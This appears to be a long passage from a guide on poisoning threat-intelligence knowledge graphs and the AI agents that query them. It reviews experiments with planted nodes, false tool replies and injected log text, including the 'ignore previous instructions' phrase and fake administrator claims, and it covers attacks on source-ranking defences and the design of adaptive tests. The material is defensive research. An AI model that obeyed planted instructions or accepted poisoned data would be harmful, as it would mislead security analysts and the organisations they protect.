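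Claude Sonnet 4.6's score depends on how its answers are marked. It added caveats to 6 of its 30 answers, and the raters first marked those six as "mixed". The researchers later counted them as acceptances because they still said the function was protected. If the six are not counted as acceptances, the model's rate drops from 100% to 80%, while the other eight models stay at 100%.

The researchers also varied the attacker's skill, using three of the models:

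| Attacker's skill | What the planted data looked like | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Suspicious names, such as "hack_sanitize_v2" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic | Reasonable names, but a detail such as the file type is wrong | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Competent | Correct names and a reference to OWASP, a well-known source of security guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
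| Expert | Also cites a fake code review, penetration test and audit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The paper says these figures use strict marking, which conflicts with the 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the competent level.)

The models rejected false data only when it looked wrong. In the scenario with insecure code, they accepted the false data in 0% to 20% of trials because they recognised the code as bad practice. A false malware remedy would often not look wrong, because the same remedy is correct for other malware.

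These results come from one graph of source code, so they don't give a success rate for threat intelligence. The agents in the main experiment had only one tool and no way to check its output. The study didn't compare them with human analysts, who might have given the same answer from the same query result. Still, three planted nodes among 42 million were enough to mislead the agents when a query returned them.

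A team can check whether its threat graph meets the five conditions that the researchers consider necessary for the attack: agents query a structured store, an attacker can write to it, entries carry no record of their origin, agents treat query results as true, and nobody compares entries with the original source.

### Small changes that can mislead a tester

Acceptance depended heavily on how the question was worded. When three models were asked to analyse the function's security, instead of whether it was protected, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to hedge when they weren't asked for a verdict, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that they detected the false data. A tester should therefore use the questions that analysts ask in practice, and record separately whether the answer repeats the false fact and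 whether it includes a warning about it.

Acceptance also depended on how the data reached the model. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted the planted chain when the researchers pasted it into the prompt as text, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it in 20% of trials. All four accepted it in every trial when it came from a tool. A tester who only pasted text would have passed all four models. But tools don't always increase acceptance. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in every trial with pasted text, and in as few as 40% of trials when a simulated tool returned plain text instead of structured data.

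A third source of error was the label "SecurityTest_V2_". The researchers put it in front of each planted node's name because people were using the graph and the nodes had to be easy to find and delete. With pasted text, three models accepted the claim more often when the label was present, although the researchers describe it as a slight cue for scepticism. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each accepted the claim in 100% of trials with the label and 0% without it, while GPT-5-mini accepted it in 13% with the label and 0% without. The main tool experiment left the label out, so this problem doesn't affect its 269 trials, but the pasted-text results look fragile. A tester who works on an isolated copy of the graph doesn't need a label and can list the planted facts in a separate file.

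### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the graph experiment on newer models, but two later studies tested how models respond to false tool replies. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the replies of three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. Across 14 models, agents passed on plausible false content in 68% of cases with search, 40% with summaries and 36% with code. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did so about half the time in a smaller search test. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer in 33% to 40% of cases.

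These rates are well below 100% but still high for models that often knew the right answer. Agents were also more likely to accept false answers about facts that change quickly, which is a concern for threat intelligence. Across the search and code tests, only 4% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. Yet one version of Qwen noted a conflict in its reasoning in 96% of the cases where it went on to give a false result from the code tool.

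Whether models accepted false output more often from a tool than from the user depended on the tool. In six models, acceptance of false code output fell from 40% to 2% when the user supplied the same output as text. For search results, acceptance was 75% through the tool and 77% from the user. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) also found mixed results with Claude Opus 5. The model had to say which colour code belonged to an item, and could decline to answer. It accepted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, but never when the code appeared only in one of the model's own earlier messages. Bronder then announced both a tool result and a text record in advance and placed them in the final message, with the tool result first. The model accepted the false code in 60 of 60 trials when the text record contained it, and in 57 of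 60 when the tool result did.

The first tool test gave 14 acceptances out of 24, but repeating it four days later gave 7. The cause is unknown and could be chance. Testers should still repeat important tests on different days, especially with hosted models.

The team should also run the test questions without any graph. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that misleading tool replies can make an agent perform worse than it would with no tool. For example, suppose an agent answers 60% of remedy questions correctly with no graph, 90% with a clean graph and 40% with a poisoned one. Comparing only the clean and poisoned results would show that poisoning does harm, but not that the team would be better off disconnecting the poisoned graph.

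### Defences against false replies

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues examined six defences:

| Defence | Effect on false data | Effect on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Stops attackers from writing through the agent's tool | No false alarms, but legitimate writes need another route |
| A second source that contradicts the graph | Acceptance fell from 100% to 0%, 0% and 25% in three models | No figure |
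| Graph history | Exposed new nodes, but models still accepted 97% to 100% of altered properties | No figure |
| A prompt naming the suspected false fact | Models caught 97% to 100% through a tool, 27% to 100% as pasted text | No figure |
| A general prompt to doubt the data | Models flagged 73% to 100% | Models flagged the same 73% to 100% |
| Stricter system instructions | No measurable effect | No figure |

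Read-only access is the easiest defence to add, because it usually takes one change to the database connection, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It can't stop false facts that arrive through the extraction pipeline or an administrator's account. Truta (2026) argues in *Structure Is Not Security* that, for agents that use a graph as memory, defences in the database are in the wrong place because an attacker can poison the graph through extraction.

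For the second-source test, the researchers gave agents a tool that searched the actual source code. The search showed that the supposed safety function didn't exist, and most agents reported the contradiction. The test had only ten trials per model, and the marking was more lenient than in the main experiment. The researchers marked four of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten answers as "mixed" and did not count them as acceptances. If all four accepted the claim with caveats, the model's acceptance rate would be 40% instead of 0%.

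The second source also has to contradict the false fact clearly. In an earlier trial, an agent searched the company's task records and found no mention of the safety function, but dismissed this because not every code change appears there. A threat report that doesn't mention a remedy would be similarly weak evidence against that remedy. Two vendor feeds that copy from each other would not count as independent sources.

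Graph history, which let agents compare the current graph with an earlier version, helped when a node had suddenly appeared. But when an existing function's record changed from unsafe to safe, the models interpreted the change as a fix to the function. Such changes are also normal in a threat graph, where a flaw with no remedy may have a patch a week later.

#### Why general doubt failed

After each model answered, the researchers asked it to review the quality and origin of its evidence. Each model then raised concerns about poisoned and clean data at the same rate, which was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96.7% for GPT-5-mini and 73.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

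A warning is only useful if it is more likely for false data than for true data. Let π be the share of replies that are poisoned, *c* the share of poisoned replies that the model flags and *f* the share of clean replies that it flags. The share of warnings that are correct is then

π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*).

If *c* and *f* are equal, this reduces to π. For example, if 10 of 1,000 replies are poisoned and the model flags 96.7% of poisoned and clean replies alike, an analyst gets 967 warnings, of which about 1% are correct, the same rate as picking replies at random. The general prompt gave the models a reason to be cautious but no evidence for telling a planted function from a real one.

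With the specific prompt, the models were asked whether an attacker could have planted the named function. This prompt worked much better on poisoned data, but without a false-alarm rate on clean data, it is unclear whether the models detected the poison or answered yes because the question suggested it. Someone must also suspect the right fact before they can write the prompt.

Stricter system instructions told agents to verify every tool reply independently. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and then accepted the data anyway. The main experiment gave them only one tool, so they had no other tool to verify the data with. A similar instruction helped somewhat in Yang and colleagues' tests, where agents could search again or rerun code. It lowered acceptance of false search results from 75% to 70% and of false code results from 40% to 30%, with almost no loss of accuracy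 on correct replies. Telling models to compare replies with their own knowledge reduced acceptance of false search results further, to 68%, but lowered accuracy on correct ones from 94% to 91%.

A checking tool may matter more than the wording. In a separate run by Bronder, Claude Opus 5 could look up each code in a reliable source. It did so in all 144 trials and never accepted a false code. The run also changed other parts of the set-up, so the tool may not explain the whole result, and a threat-intelligence team will seldom have a source that is always right.

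Labeling the data was less effective. In Yang and colleagues' tests, marking search results as low-reliability reduced average acceptance from 75% to 70%. Bronder added fields that marked a record as unchecked, and the model still accepted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. It also used correct records less often, choosing the right code in 3 of 12 trials instead of 11. A team that knows a source is unreliable should probably remove facts from that source before they reach the agent.

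### Poisoned logs

Agents in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation for attacks, also read telemetry (the logs, alerts and measurements that computers produce). Attackers write part of this material. Login logs record the username they typed, and web server logs record the address they requested. They can plant instructions or false evidence in these fields without access to the logging system.

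Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how planted instructions affected GPT-4o-mini. Each test included 120 log entries from simulated attacks. In each cell below, the first figure is the attack's success rate without a defence. The second is the rate when the prompt marked log fields as untrusted and the software restricted the output to a fixed set of answers.

| Planted text | Labelling entries | Summarising entries | Recommending a response |
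|---|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0%, 0% | 7%, 0% | 9%, 1% |
| A false claim to be an administrator | 68%, 33% | 49%, 24% | 34%, 20% |
| Fake formatting that marks the end of the log and a harmless verdict | 17%, 16% | 96%, 38% | 39%, 10% |

The best-known injection, "ignore previous instructions", was the weakest, so a test that used only that one would have made the system look safe. Successful injections also left few obvious signs in the summaries. Without a defence, the fake formatting led the model to leave out the attack or play it down, but almost never to call an entry harmless outright.

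These results come from one older model and artificial logs, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulation of the model, based on earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would make 92% of malicious entries look harmless, but the real figure was 0%. A simulation is useful for debugging a test, but not for deciding whether an agent is safe.

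Two presentations at DEF CON 34, a 2026 hacker conference, covered agents in the same setting. Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, altered one piece of evidence at a time and found that a single field could change an agent's verdict while its explanation remained coherent. Wilson recommends monitoring first for alerts that the agent wrongly closes, because nobody may look at them again. Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, traced which attacker-written fields reach a company's agents through its log system. Neither abstract gives success rates.

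False telemetry can also mislead an agent without containing instructions, much as a false fact in a graph can. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. Schneier's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) describes one result, in which false data led agents to replace a software package with an older, vulnerable version. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a filter that uses the structure of the telemetry blocked the attacks without reducing normal performance.

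Limiting what an agent can do offers protection even if a filter for planted instructions fails. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) combines such a filter with a fixed list of permitted actions. The filter raised detection from 25% to 94.5%, with false alarms on 0.1% of clean inputs. A false remedy would probably pass the filter because it contains no instruction, but the agent could still choose only from the list. It could not run an arbitrary command, though it could still perform a useless password reset.

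### When threat reports disagree

Threat reports often contradict each other even when nobody has poisoned them. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines the mistakes of 15 language models on tasks such as naming an attacker or recommending a patch. Human annotators linked 22.3% of cases to conflicting reports and 14.0% to old information that contradicted newer reports, and a case could have several causes. The paper isn't clear about whether these are percentages of all cases or only of failures, so they are better for comparing causes than for estimating an error rate.

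For example, after a group known as Hafnium attacked Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, some advisories said that installing the patches solved the problem. Others warned that the attackers' web shells, small programs that give remote access, could remain after patching. A system using Qwen relied on the advisories that said patching was enough and overestimated the protection. An attacker could deliberately create the same kind of conflict by publishing a report that says no further cleaning is necessary.

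The models were also poor at recognising deception. The best one had an F1 of 0.68 on a test of false flags, evidence that attackers plant to blame someone else.

Meng and colleagues reduced these errors by using software to group reports that agreed with each other, so that the model saw separate accounts instead of a mixed list, and by changing the model's instructions. The model had to state which source made each claim, and either justify a choice or say what further evidence would settle the matter. Conflicting reports then accounted for about 4% of cases in general-purpose models and 3% in specialised security agents. For general-purpose models, grouping alone brought the figure to 7%, compared with 15% for the new instructions alone. Because models could decline to choose, some of the improvement may consist of refusals, which the results table doesn't show separately.

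They also tested whether an answer stayed the same when they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as a report's date or the victim's industry. Combining the answers to these altered versions raised F1 on the false-flag test by up to 0.115. This method can expose a model that relies on irrelevant details, but it would probably miss a planted remedy, because every version would contain the same false remedy.

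## Screening sources and facts before they enter the graph

Because AI agents tend to believe whatever the graph returns, a team needs to check reports, and the facts extracted from them, before they reach the graph. A new report can go through seven checks, roughly in this order:

| Check | What it stops | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and origin | Fakes under a known source's name, and changes made on the way | Steals the source's account or key, or publishes under another name |
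| Format | Malformed records and crude planted instructions | Writes a false claim in the correct format |
| Source reputation | Reports from new or disreputable accounts | Builds, buys or steals a good reputation |
| Agreement with independent sources | A lone fabricated report | Publishes several fakes, or gets others to copy one |
| Fit with existing facts | Claims that look out of place in the graph | Picks a plausible false fact, or claims a recent change |
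| Quarantine | Immediate use of an unconfirmed claim | Supplies the missing confirmation, or waits |
| Human review | Claims that an expert can disprove | Floods the reviewers, or writes about something nobody can check yet |

### Signatures, origin and format

A publisher can digitally sign a threat report, just as it can sign a model file. An attacker then can't post a fake report under a vendor's name or alter the remedy in a real one as it passes through a feed.

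A valid signature shows who sent a claim but doesn't show that the claim is true. In 2013 intruders took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely announced that bomb blasts at the White House had injured President Obama. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) reports that the Dow Jones share index fell 145 points in two minutes. The account was genuine, so a check of the sender would have passed. A source can also publish false data itself, as Kaspersky did with its fake detections in 2010, and a valid signature would only have made that data more convincing.

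Recording where each fact came from is still worthwhile, because it lets a team undo mistakes. *TRACE-CTI* (Valletta, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that stores the raw output of extraction models separately from trusted facts. Every extracted claim stays linked to its source text, the model and settings that produced it, and any later decision to trust it. If a blog turns out to be fake, the team can find every claim that came from it and withdraw them without erasing the history. LightRAG's merged descriptions, which let false claims past He's source filter, had no such record.

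The format check looks for required fields, valid dates, well-formed addresses and permitted combinations of types. It mostly catches accidental errors. *Coherence by Construction* (Fahim and Hossain, 2026) uses language models to help invent whole threat graphs and a simple program to convert them to STIX. The program allows a relation only if its types appear on a list derived from the standard, and it creates every node that a relation mentions, so its relations can't break those rules. An attacker could use the same kind of converter for false facts.

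### Scoring a source's reputation

Khurana and colleagues built an early reputation score for threat intelligence from Reddit. They collected 14,500 posts from security forums, had graduate students label a sample of 2,000 as credible or not, and kept the 1,206 on which the students agreed well enough. One model represented each post by the sum of the embeddings of its security terms. Another used details of the post and its author, such as the post's length, votes and links and the age of the author's account.

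The reputation score compares a post's distance from the centre of the credible posts, *d*(cred), with its distance from the centre of the others, *d*(non):

score = 1 − *d*(cred)/(*d*(cred) + *d*(non))

One post claimed that an exploit for an add-on to the Joomla website software "just works". Its distances were 0.00697 and 0.02646, which gives a score of 0.79. The score shows that the post used much the same vocabulary as credible posts, but calculating it did not require running the exploit.

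The combined model was right 71.5% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time. It accepted 26% of the non-credible posts and rejected 31% of the credible ones. The strongest signs of credibility included a long post, a link to a well-regarded site and an author with many upvoted contributions. An attacker can produce all three by writing at length, linking to a real news story and buying an established account. Older posts also tended to look more credible, which counts against the first person to report a new threat.

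### RAGRank

*RAGRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) judges a report by how other reports build on it. It adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links they received. Many threat reports don't cite each other formally, so a language model compares pairs of similar reports and rates from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues the older one. RAGRank then adds a citation from the newer report to the older one, weighted by that rating.

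The basic score of document *i* is

α(*i*) = (1 − β)/*n* + β × Σ [*w*(*j*, *i*)/*W*(*j*)] × α(*j*)

The sum covers every document *j* that cites *i*. Here *n* is the number of documents, *w*(*j*, *i*) is the weight of the citation, and *W*(*j*) is the total weight of all *j*'s citations. Jia and colleagues set β to 0.85, so every document gets a small fixed share and passes 85% of its score to the documents it cites.

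Suppose there are four reports on BrickerBot. A is the original analysis, and B continues it. C, the newest genuine report, continues A with weight 0.9 and B with weight 0.6, so 60% of what it passes on goes to A and 40% to B. D is a fake that recommends a credential reset, and nothing cites it.

- The fixed share is 0.15/4 = 0.0375. C and D get only this, because nothing cites either of them.
- B gets 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.0375 ≈ 0.050.
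- A gets 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.050 + 0.6 × 0.0375) ≈ 0.099.

The original analysis comes out well ahead of the fake, but the newest genuine report scores no better than the fake.

RAGRank makes two adjustments that partly address this. After a set period, a document's score starts to fall, by one percentage point a month in the tests. A document also gains credit from the average score of its authors' earlier work, so a new report by a respected analyst starts higher. If a report has several authors, the published formula adds up their credit, although the text describes an average. A system that followed the formula would give a fake report more credit for listing more well-known names. Finally, RAGRank rescales all scores to between 0 and 1.

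#### How fake sources can raise each other's rank

Suppose the attacker publishes two more reports that continue D. With six documents, the fixed share is 0.15/6 = 0.025, and D's score becomes 0.025 + 0.85 × (0.025 + 0.025) = 0.0675, which is just enough to overtake A.

If the system uses ordinary citations instead of inferred ones, the attacker needs only one extra report, E. D and E cite each other and nothing else, so each passes 85% of its score to the other. With five documents, each score *x* satisfies *x* = 0.03 + 0.85*x*, so *x* = 0.2.

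| Document | Original four | Two later fakes cite D | D and E cite each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original analysis | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.079 |
| B, follow-up | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| C, newest genuine report | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| D, fake | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.200 |

Inferred citations prevent the loop as long as the dates are right, because an older report can't continue a newer one. They don't prevent the attack in the middle column. An attacker would need many more fake reports for a much-discussed threat, but a new threat may have only a few genuine reports to outrank.

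A team could give the fixed share only to documents from vetted sources. D and its helpers would then score 0, however many there were, unless a vetted report led to one of them. A true report from an unknown researcher would also score 0 until a vetted source picked it up.

#### Results

RAGRank filters passages when a system retrieves them to answer a question, though a team could apply the same score before material enters the graph. The system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs by similarity, then keeps the half with the highest RAGRank scores. On a general question-answering dataset with one to five poisoned documents per question, this improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The dataset has no dates or authors, so the test left out the score's adjustments for them.

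Jia and colleagues ran small tests on threat intelligence, using about 300 excerpts and five questions about known hacking groups, each with ten poisoned passages. The system answered four questions correctly. For the one about Cozy Bear, a Wikipedia passage scored 0.92 and the highest-scoring poisoned passage scored 0.31. For the fifth question, the system retrieved only poisoned passages, so ranking couldn't help, and it declined to answer.

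They also tested an attacker who publishes a blog post calling a web domain harmless before using that domain in an attack. Without RAGRank, the system repeated the claim that the domain was benign. With RAGRank, it reported the domain's status as unknown. That was a good result, but the system might have responded the same way to a genuine early warning from an unknown author.

Jia and colleagues left attacks on RAGRank itself for later work. They suggest one in which the attacker builds authority by publishing accurate reports for a long time, then publishes a false one. A tester could simulate this by giving a fake author 5, 20 or 50 accurate reports and checking how many it takes for a false one to get through.

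### Agreement between sources

A second source adds evidence only if it didn't copy the first. Suppose each of three sources is wrong about a claim 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. If two of them copy the third, all three are wrong 10% of the time. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Credibility-Driven Quality Assessment of Multi-source Cyber Threat Intelligence* that open and commercial sources often contain duplicated data. More than a dozen vendors copied Kaspersky's fake detections, and a simple count of sources would have included each of them as separate evidence.

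A single document can also make a false claim look widely accepted. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026) invents a series of events to explain why the accepted answer changed, then lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. A screen should therefore count the sources it has retrieved itself, not the endorsements listed in a report.

Requiring several extraction models to agree can remove many extraction errors, but it also misses many true facts. Valletta and colleagues used six combinations of retrieval method and language model to label sentences in 65 threat reports with attack techniques. When they accepted any label that at least one combination produced, 25.3% of labels were correct and the system found 88.2% of the true ones. When all six had to agree, 90.6% of labels were correct, but the system found only 16.3% of the true ones. Agreement offers little protection against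 a fabricated report, because all six combinations would read the same false sentence.

*An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris, 2025) presents VeraCTI, which automatically checks threat reports against outside sources. The tool extracts a report's main claims, searches the web for related articles, and looks up addresses, file hashes and vulnerability identifiers in services such as VirusTotal. A language model then combines the findings into a probability that the report is false. The model sets the weight of each finding, so the weights may vary between reports.

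They tested it on 50 genuine reports, 50 that language models had made up and 50 genuine ones with altered details:

| Type of report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Fully fabricated | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Partly altered | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The fully fabricated reports probably made the task easier, because many described threats that didn't exist and so had no outside support. A careful attacker would be more likely to alter one detail of a real report. The genuine reports that VeraCTI rejected often described emerging threats that few other sources had covered.

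### Fit with existing facts

A screen can also judge individual facts. In *Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph Improvement with Graph Neural Networks*, Dasgupta, Piplai and colleagues trained a network to score every possible relation between two entities from 0 to 1. For the Pegasus spyware and Apple's iOS, "uses" scored 0.82 and "mitigates" 0.54. The system picks the relation with the highest score and can discard it if the score is below 0.5.

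To train the network, Dasgupta and colleagues randomly replaced 15% of the entities and relations in correct graphs and used the originals as the right answers. The network reached a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.964. They acknowledge that random replacements can be obvious and that realistic fakes remain hard to detect. An attacker wouldn't choose facts at random. The ROAR attack picks facts that fit the graph well, which is why deleting ill-fitting ones was a poor defence against it.

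Where possible, Dasgupta and colleagues also trained the network on updated reports, with newer facts replacing older ones about the same item. This helps remove outdated advice but also benefits an attacker who claims that something has recently changed, as GragPoison's texts do.

Checks on the overall shape of a graph are weaker still. Fahim and Hossain simulated cyberattacks and added a relation only when the matching event happened, so every link had a cause. They then compared these graphs with random ones of similar structure. They proved that a check can't recognise meaningful links if it relies only on features that such random graphs share. The random graphs even did better on one standard test. They studied synthetic training data, not poisoning, but the result suggests that a normal number of links or clusters isn't a good enough reason to accept new facts.

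### Quarantine and human review

Quarantine puts a doubtful fact in a separate store until someone confirms it. Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues (2026), in *From Sandbox to Enforcement*, built a version of this on OpenCTI, an open-source platform for threat intelligence. Their evidence came from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs malware and records what it does. The system gives each item one of three statuses:

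- **Corroborated:** at least one other source has reported it. Security tools may act on it automatically.
- **Attested:** only the sandbox saw it, but it is a behaviour or directly witnessed evidence. An analyst reviews it.
- **Observed:** only the sandbox saw it, and it is a passing detail such as a contacted address. Analysts can see it as background, but no tool acts on it.

The system produced 489 items from 35 malware samples, and 48 of them qualified for automatic action. That number overstates the independent support, because in 34 of the 48 cases the supporting evidence was that the file appeared in MalwareBazaar, the public collection from which the researchers had downloaded the samples. Only the other 14, or 2.9% of all 489 items, had independent support, all from ThreatFox, another public feed.

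One matching entry is enough for promotion, so an attacker who got a harmless address into ThreatFox could make it eligible for blocking. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and consider agreement between a team's own sensors more robust. They didn't connect the system to a blocking tool, so the harm from a wrong promotion is unknown.

A quarantined fact has to stay out of the merging step and embedding training, or it can affect answers without appearing in them. Bronder's tests showed that a label alone is not enough of a safeguard for AI agents.

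Human reviewers can look up a vulnerability's number, contact the vendor or try the fix on a test device. These checks take time, and an attacker can use up that time with hundreds of plausible reports. Ranade and colleagues found that reviewers who only read the text do badly. A review queue should therefore show each extracted fact with the original passage, its source and the evidence for and against the fact.

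### RAG-H: several checks in one system

Ceraku, in *RAG-H* (2026), combined most of these checks for a system that answers analysts' questions from threat reports:

1. On arrival, the system checks a document's signature, format and source, and combines the results into a trust score. It rejects documents with low scores and labels those with medium ones.
2. For each question, it retrieves relevant documents and re-ranks them by how much support they have from the rest of the collection, much as RAGRank does. Sources gain or lose credibility as analysts confirm or reject their documents.
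3. Before the language model reads a document, fixed rules delete lines that look like planted instructions.
4. If the overall trust score is too low or the system finds a contradiction, it blocks automated action and sends the case to an analyst. High-impact actions, such as isolating a computer, always need an analyst's approval.

Ceraku tested it on 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, with 100 automatically generated questions. The defense reduced the median share of poisoned documents among the five retrieved from about 60% to 40%, which is still higher than their 30% share of the collection.

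Measured accuracy was lower with the defences than without them, on both clean and poisoned collections. Ceraku explains that the defended system often declined to answer or passed the question to an analyst, and the scoring counted both as wrong. Declining can be the safer choice, but the paper doesn't give separate rates for refusals and wrong answers, so it isn't clear how much safer the remaining answers were. The defended system also responded faster, mainly because refusals are short.

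The paper concludes that checks on arrival and during retrieval reduced the "Poison Impact Rate" most, and that checks on the generated answer added less. It gives no figures to support this, not even a Poison Impact Rate, and describes no test with one layer switched off. The conclusion may be right, but the evidence is too weak to help a team decide which layers to build. Ceraku also simulated the analysts' feedback and didn't test attackers who adapt to the defences.

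Attackers could exploit the rule about contradictions itself. Khurana and colleagues describe "negative" intelligence, in which an attacker publishes a claim that a real flaw doesn't exist. Under RAG-H, such a claim could delay the response to a true report even if nobody believed it.

### Why most rejected reports are genuine

Poisoned reports are probably rare, so even an accurate screen, like the detector for Lazarus edits, will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reports are poisoned, and a screen catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 2% of genuine ones. It rejects 90 poisoned reports and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 genuine ones, so only 90 of its 2,088 rejections (4.3%) are correct.

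The screen still cuts the poisoned share of accepted reports from 0.1% to about 0.01%. But reviewing the rejected reports would take 174 hours at five minutes each. The professionals in Ranade and colleagues' test accepted 78.6% of fakes and rejected 26.4% of true texts. Reviewers with the same error rates would let 71 of the 90 poisoned reports back in and throw out 527 of the genuine ones.

Published screens have higher error rates than this example. Their test sets were far from typical, so these projections are only rough:

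| Screen | Poisoned reports rejected, of 100 | Genuine reports rejected, of 99,900 | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| VeraCTI, against fully fabricated reports | 96 | 11,988 | 0.8% |
| Reddit reputation model | 74 | about 30,600 | 0.2% |

A tester who uses equal numbers of genuine and fake reports will miss this problem. Measuring the false positive rate requires a large set of genuine reports, since 50 are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

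### The cost of delay

A screen is most likely to hold back genuine reports when they describe new threats, because those reports have few citations, little outside support and sometimes an unknown author. Delaying these reports also does the most harm. A team that waited for the official US vulnerability database to confirm a flaw first mentioned on social media could lose months of warning.

In the example screen, holding all the rejected reports delays 1,998 genuine ones and stops 90 poisoned ones. By this rough measure, holding them is worthwhile only if the average poisoned report would do more than about 22 times (1,998/90) as much harm as delaying a genuine one. A poisoned report might do that much harm if it could make software shut down a hospital's network, but it probably wouldn't if it were a note that an analyst will read and check.

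How strictly a team screens a fact should depend on how the fact will be used. The team can show analysts an unconfirmed report immediately, labeled with its source and status, while keeping its claims out of the main graph and away from automated tools. Each withheld claim needs a review deadline, and someone has to decide whether to release it, because an attacker could wait out a deadline that triggered automatic release.

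To measure the delay that quarantine causes, a tester can replay old reports in their original order, using only the sources that existed at the time. The tester can then record how long the first true report of each threat spent in quarantine and how many attacks began before that report left quarantine.

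## Deciding whether the system has passed

A system passes a poisoning test if the attacks that the testers tried, at the budgets they tried, succeeded no more often than the plan allowed. Other attacks might still work. A pass is stronger evidence of resilience if the testers ran more trials and the attackers understood the defences better. The team also has to decide whether the wrong answers and delayed reports that the defences cause are acceptable.

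### What zero successes can show

Suppose an attack fails in all 30 trials. Its true success rate could still be well above zero, because an attack that works one time in twenty would fail 30 times in a row about 21% of the time. A Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count. With no successes in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate *p* at which *n* straight failures would have a probability of only 2.5%:

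(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

The limit is 11.6% for 30 trials and 1.2% for 300. Lowering it to 5% takes 72 trials, and lowering it to 1% takes 368. Some testers use a one-sided limit, which replaces 0.025 with 0.05 and gives 9.5% for 30 trials, so the plan should state which limit applies.

The same calculation gives a lower limit when an attack succeeds in every trial. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran 30 trials for each model in their main graph experiment. For a model that accepted the false claim in all 30, the lower limit on the acceptance rate is 88.4%, so a result of 100% means the true rate is probably at least 88%.

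These limits assume independent trials. If a tester asks 30 questions ten times each, the ten answers to one question will probably resemble each other, and the 300 answers contain less information than 300 separate questions would. A common correction is

effective trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *N* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of repeats per question, and *r* is the correlation between repeats. With *r* = 0.5, the 300 answers count as about 55 trials, and the upper limit is 6.5% instead of 1.2%. If the repeats always agree, they count as 30.

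A good system can also fail a small test by chance. Suppose the plan requires the upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate to be no more than 5%. With 120 trials, the system passes only if the attack succeeds at most once. If the attack's true success rate is 1%, the system will still fail about a third of the time. With 300 trials, the system can pass with up to seven attack successes, and at the same true rate it will pass about 99% of the time.

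The interval covers only chance variation in the attack tested. More trials don't show whether a real attacker could succeed with a different attack. A team that uses an isolation forest could run Utomo and colleagues' attack with the rarest trigger values 300 times, see no successes and report an upper limit of 1.2% on the success rate. The same attack with high but not extreme values would still get most of its poison past the filter.

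### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) warns that testing a defence against a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is, and that stronger adaptive attacks have overturned many published claims.

Two defences against malware backdoors each worked against one attack and failed against another. The isolation forest caught rare trigger values but missed nearly all the common ones, which an attacker who knew about the filter would choose. MNTD did well against an older backdoor but little better than guessing against the newer Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor.

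Knowing the defence doesn't always help an attacker. It helped only slightly against Guo's voting embeddings and not at all against the combined defences in He's study. But the attackers in that study never got a document onto the approved list, which is the first thing to try against a source filter.

To rerun a test with an attacker who knows the defence:

1. Give the attacker the defence's code, settings and thresholds. Someone who didn't build the defence should play the attacker.
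2. Write down what each defence assumes. An outlier filter assumes that poison looks unusual, and a source filter assumes that approved sources are honest.
3. Run the attack with the defence off. If it fails there too, fix the attack first.
4. Design a new attack that violates one of the assumptions, and include the defence in the attacker's calculations.
5. Let the attacker practise on a development copy, with a fixed number of days and queries.
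6. Freeze the attack and score it once, on targets that the attacker has not practised on.
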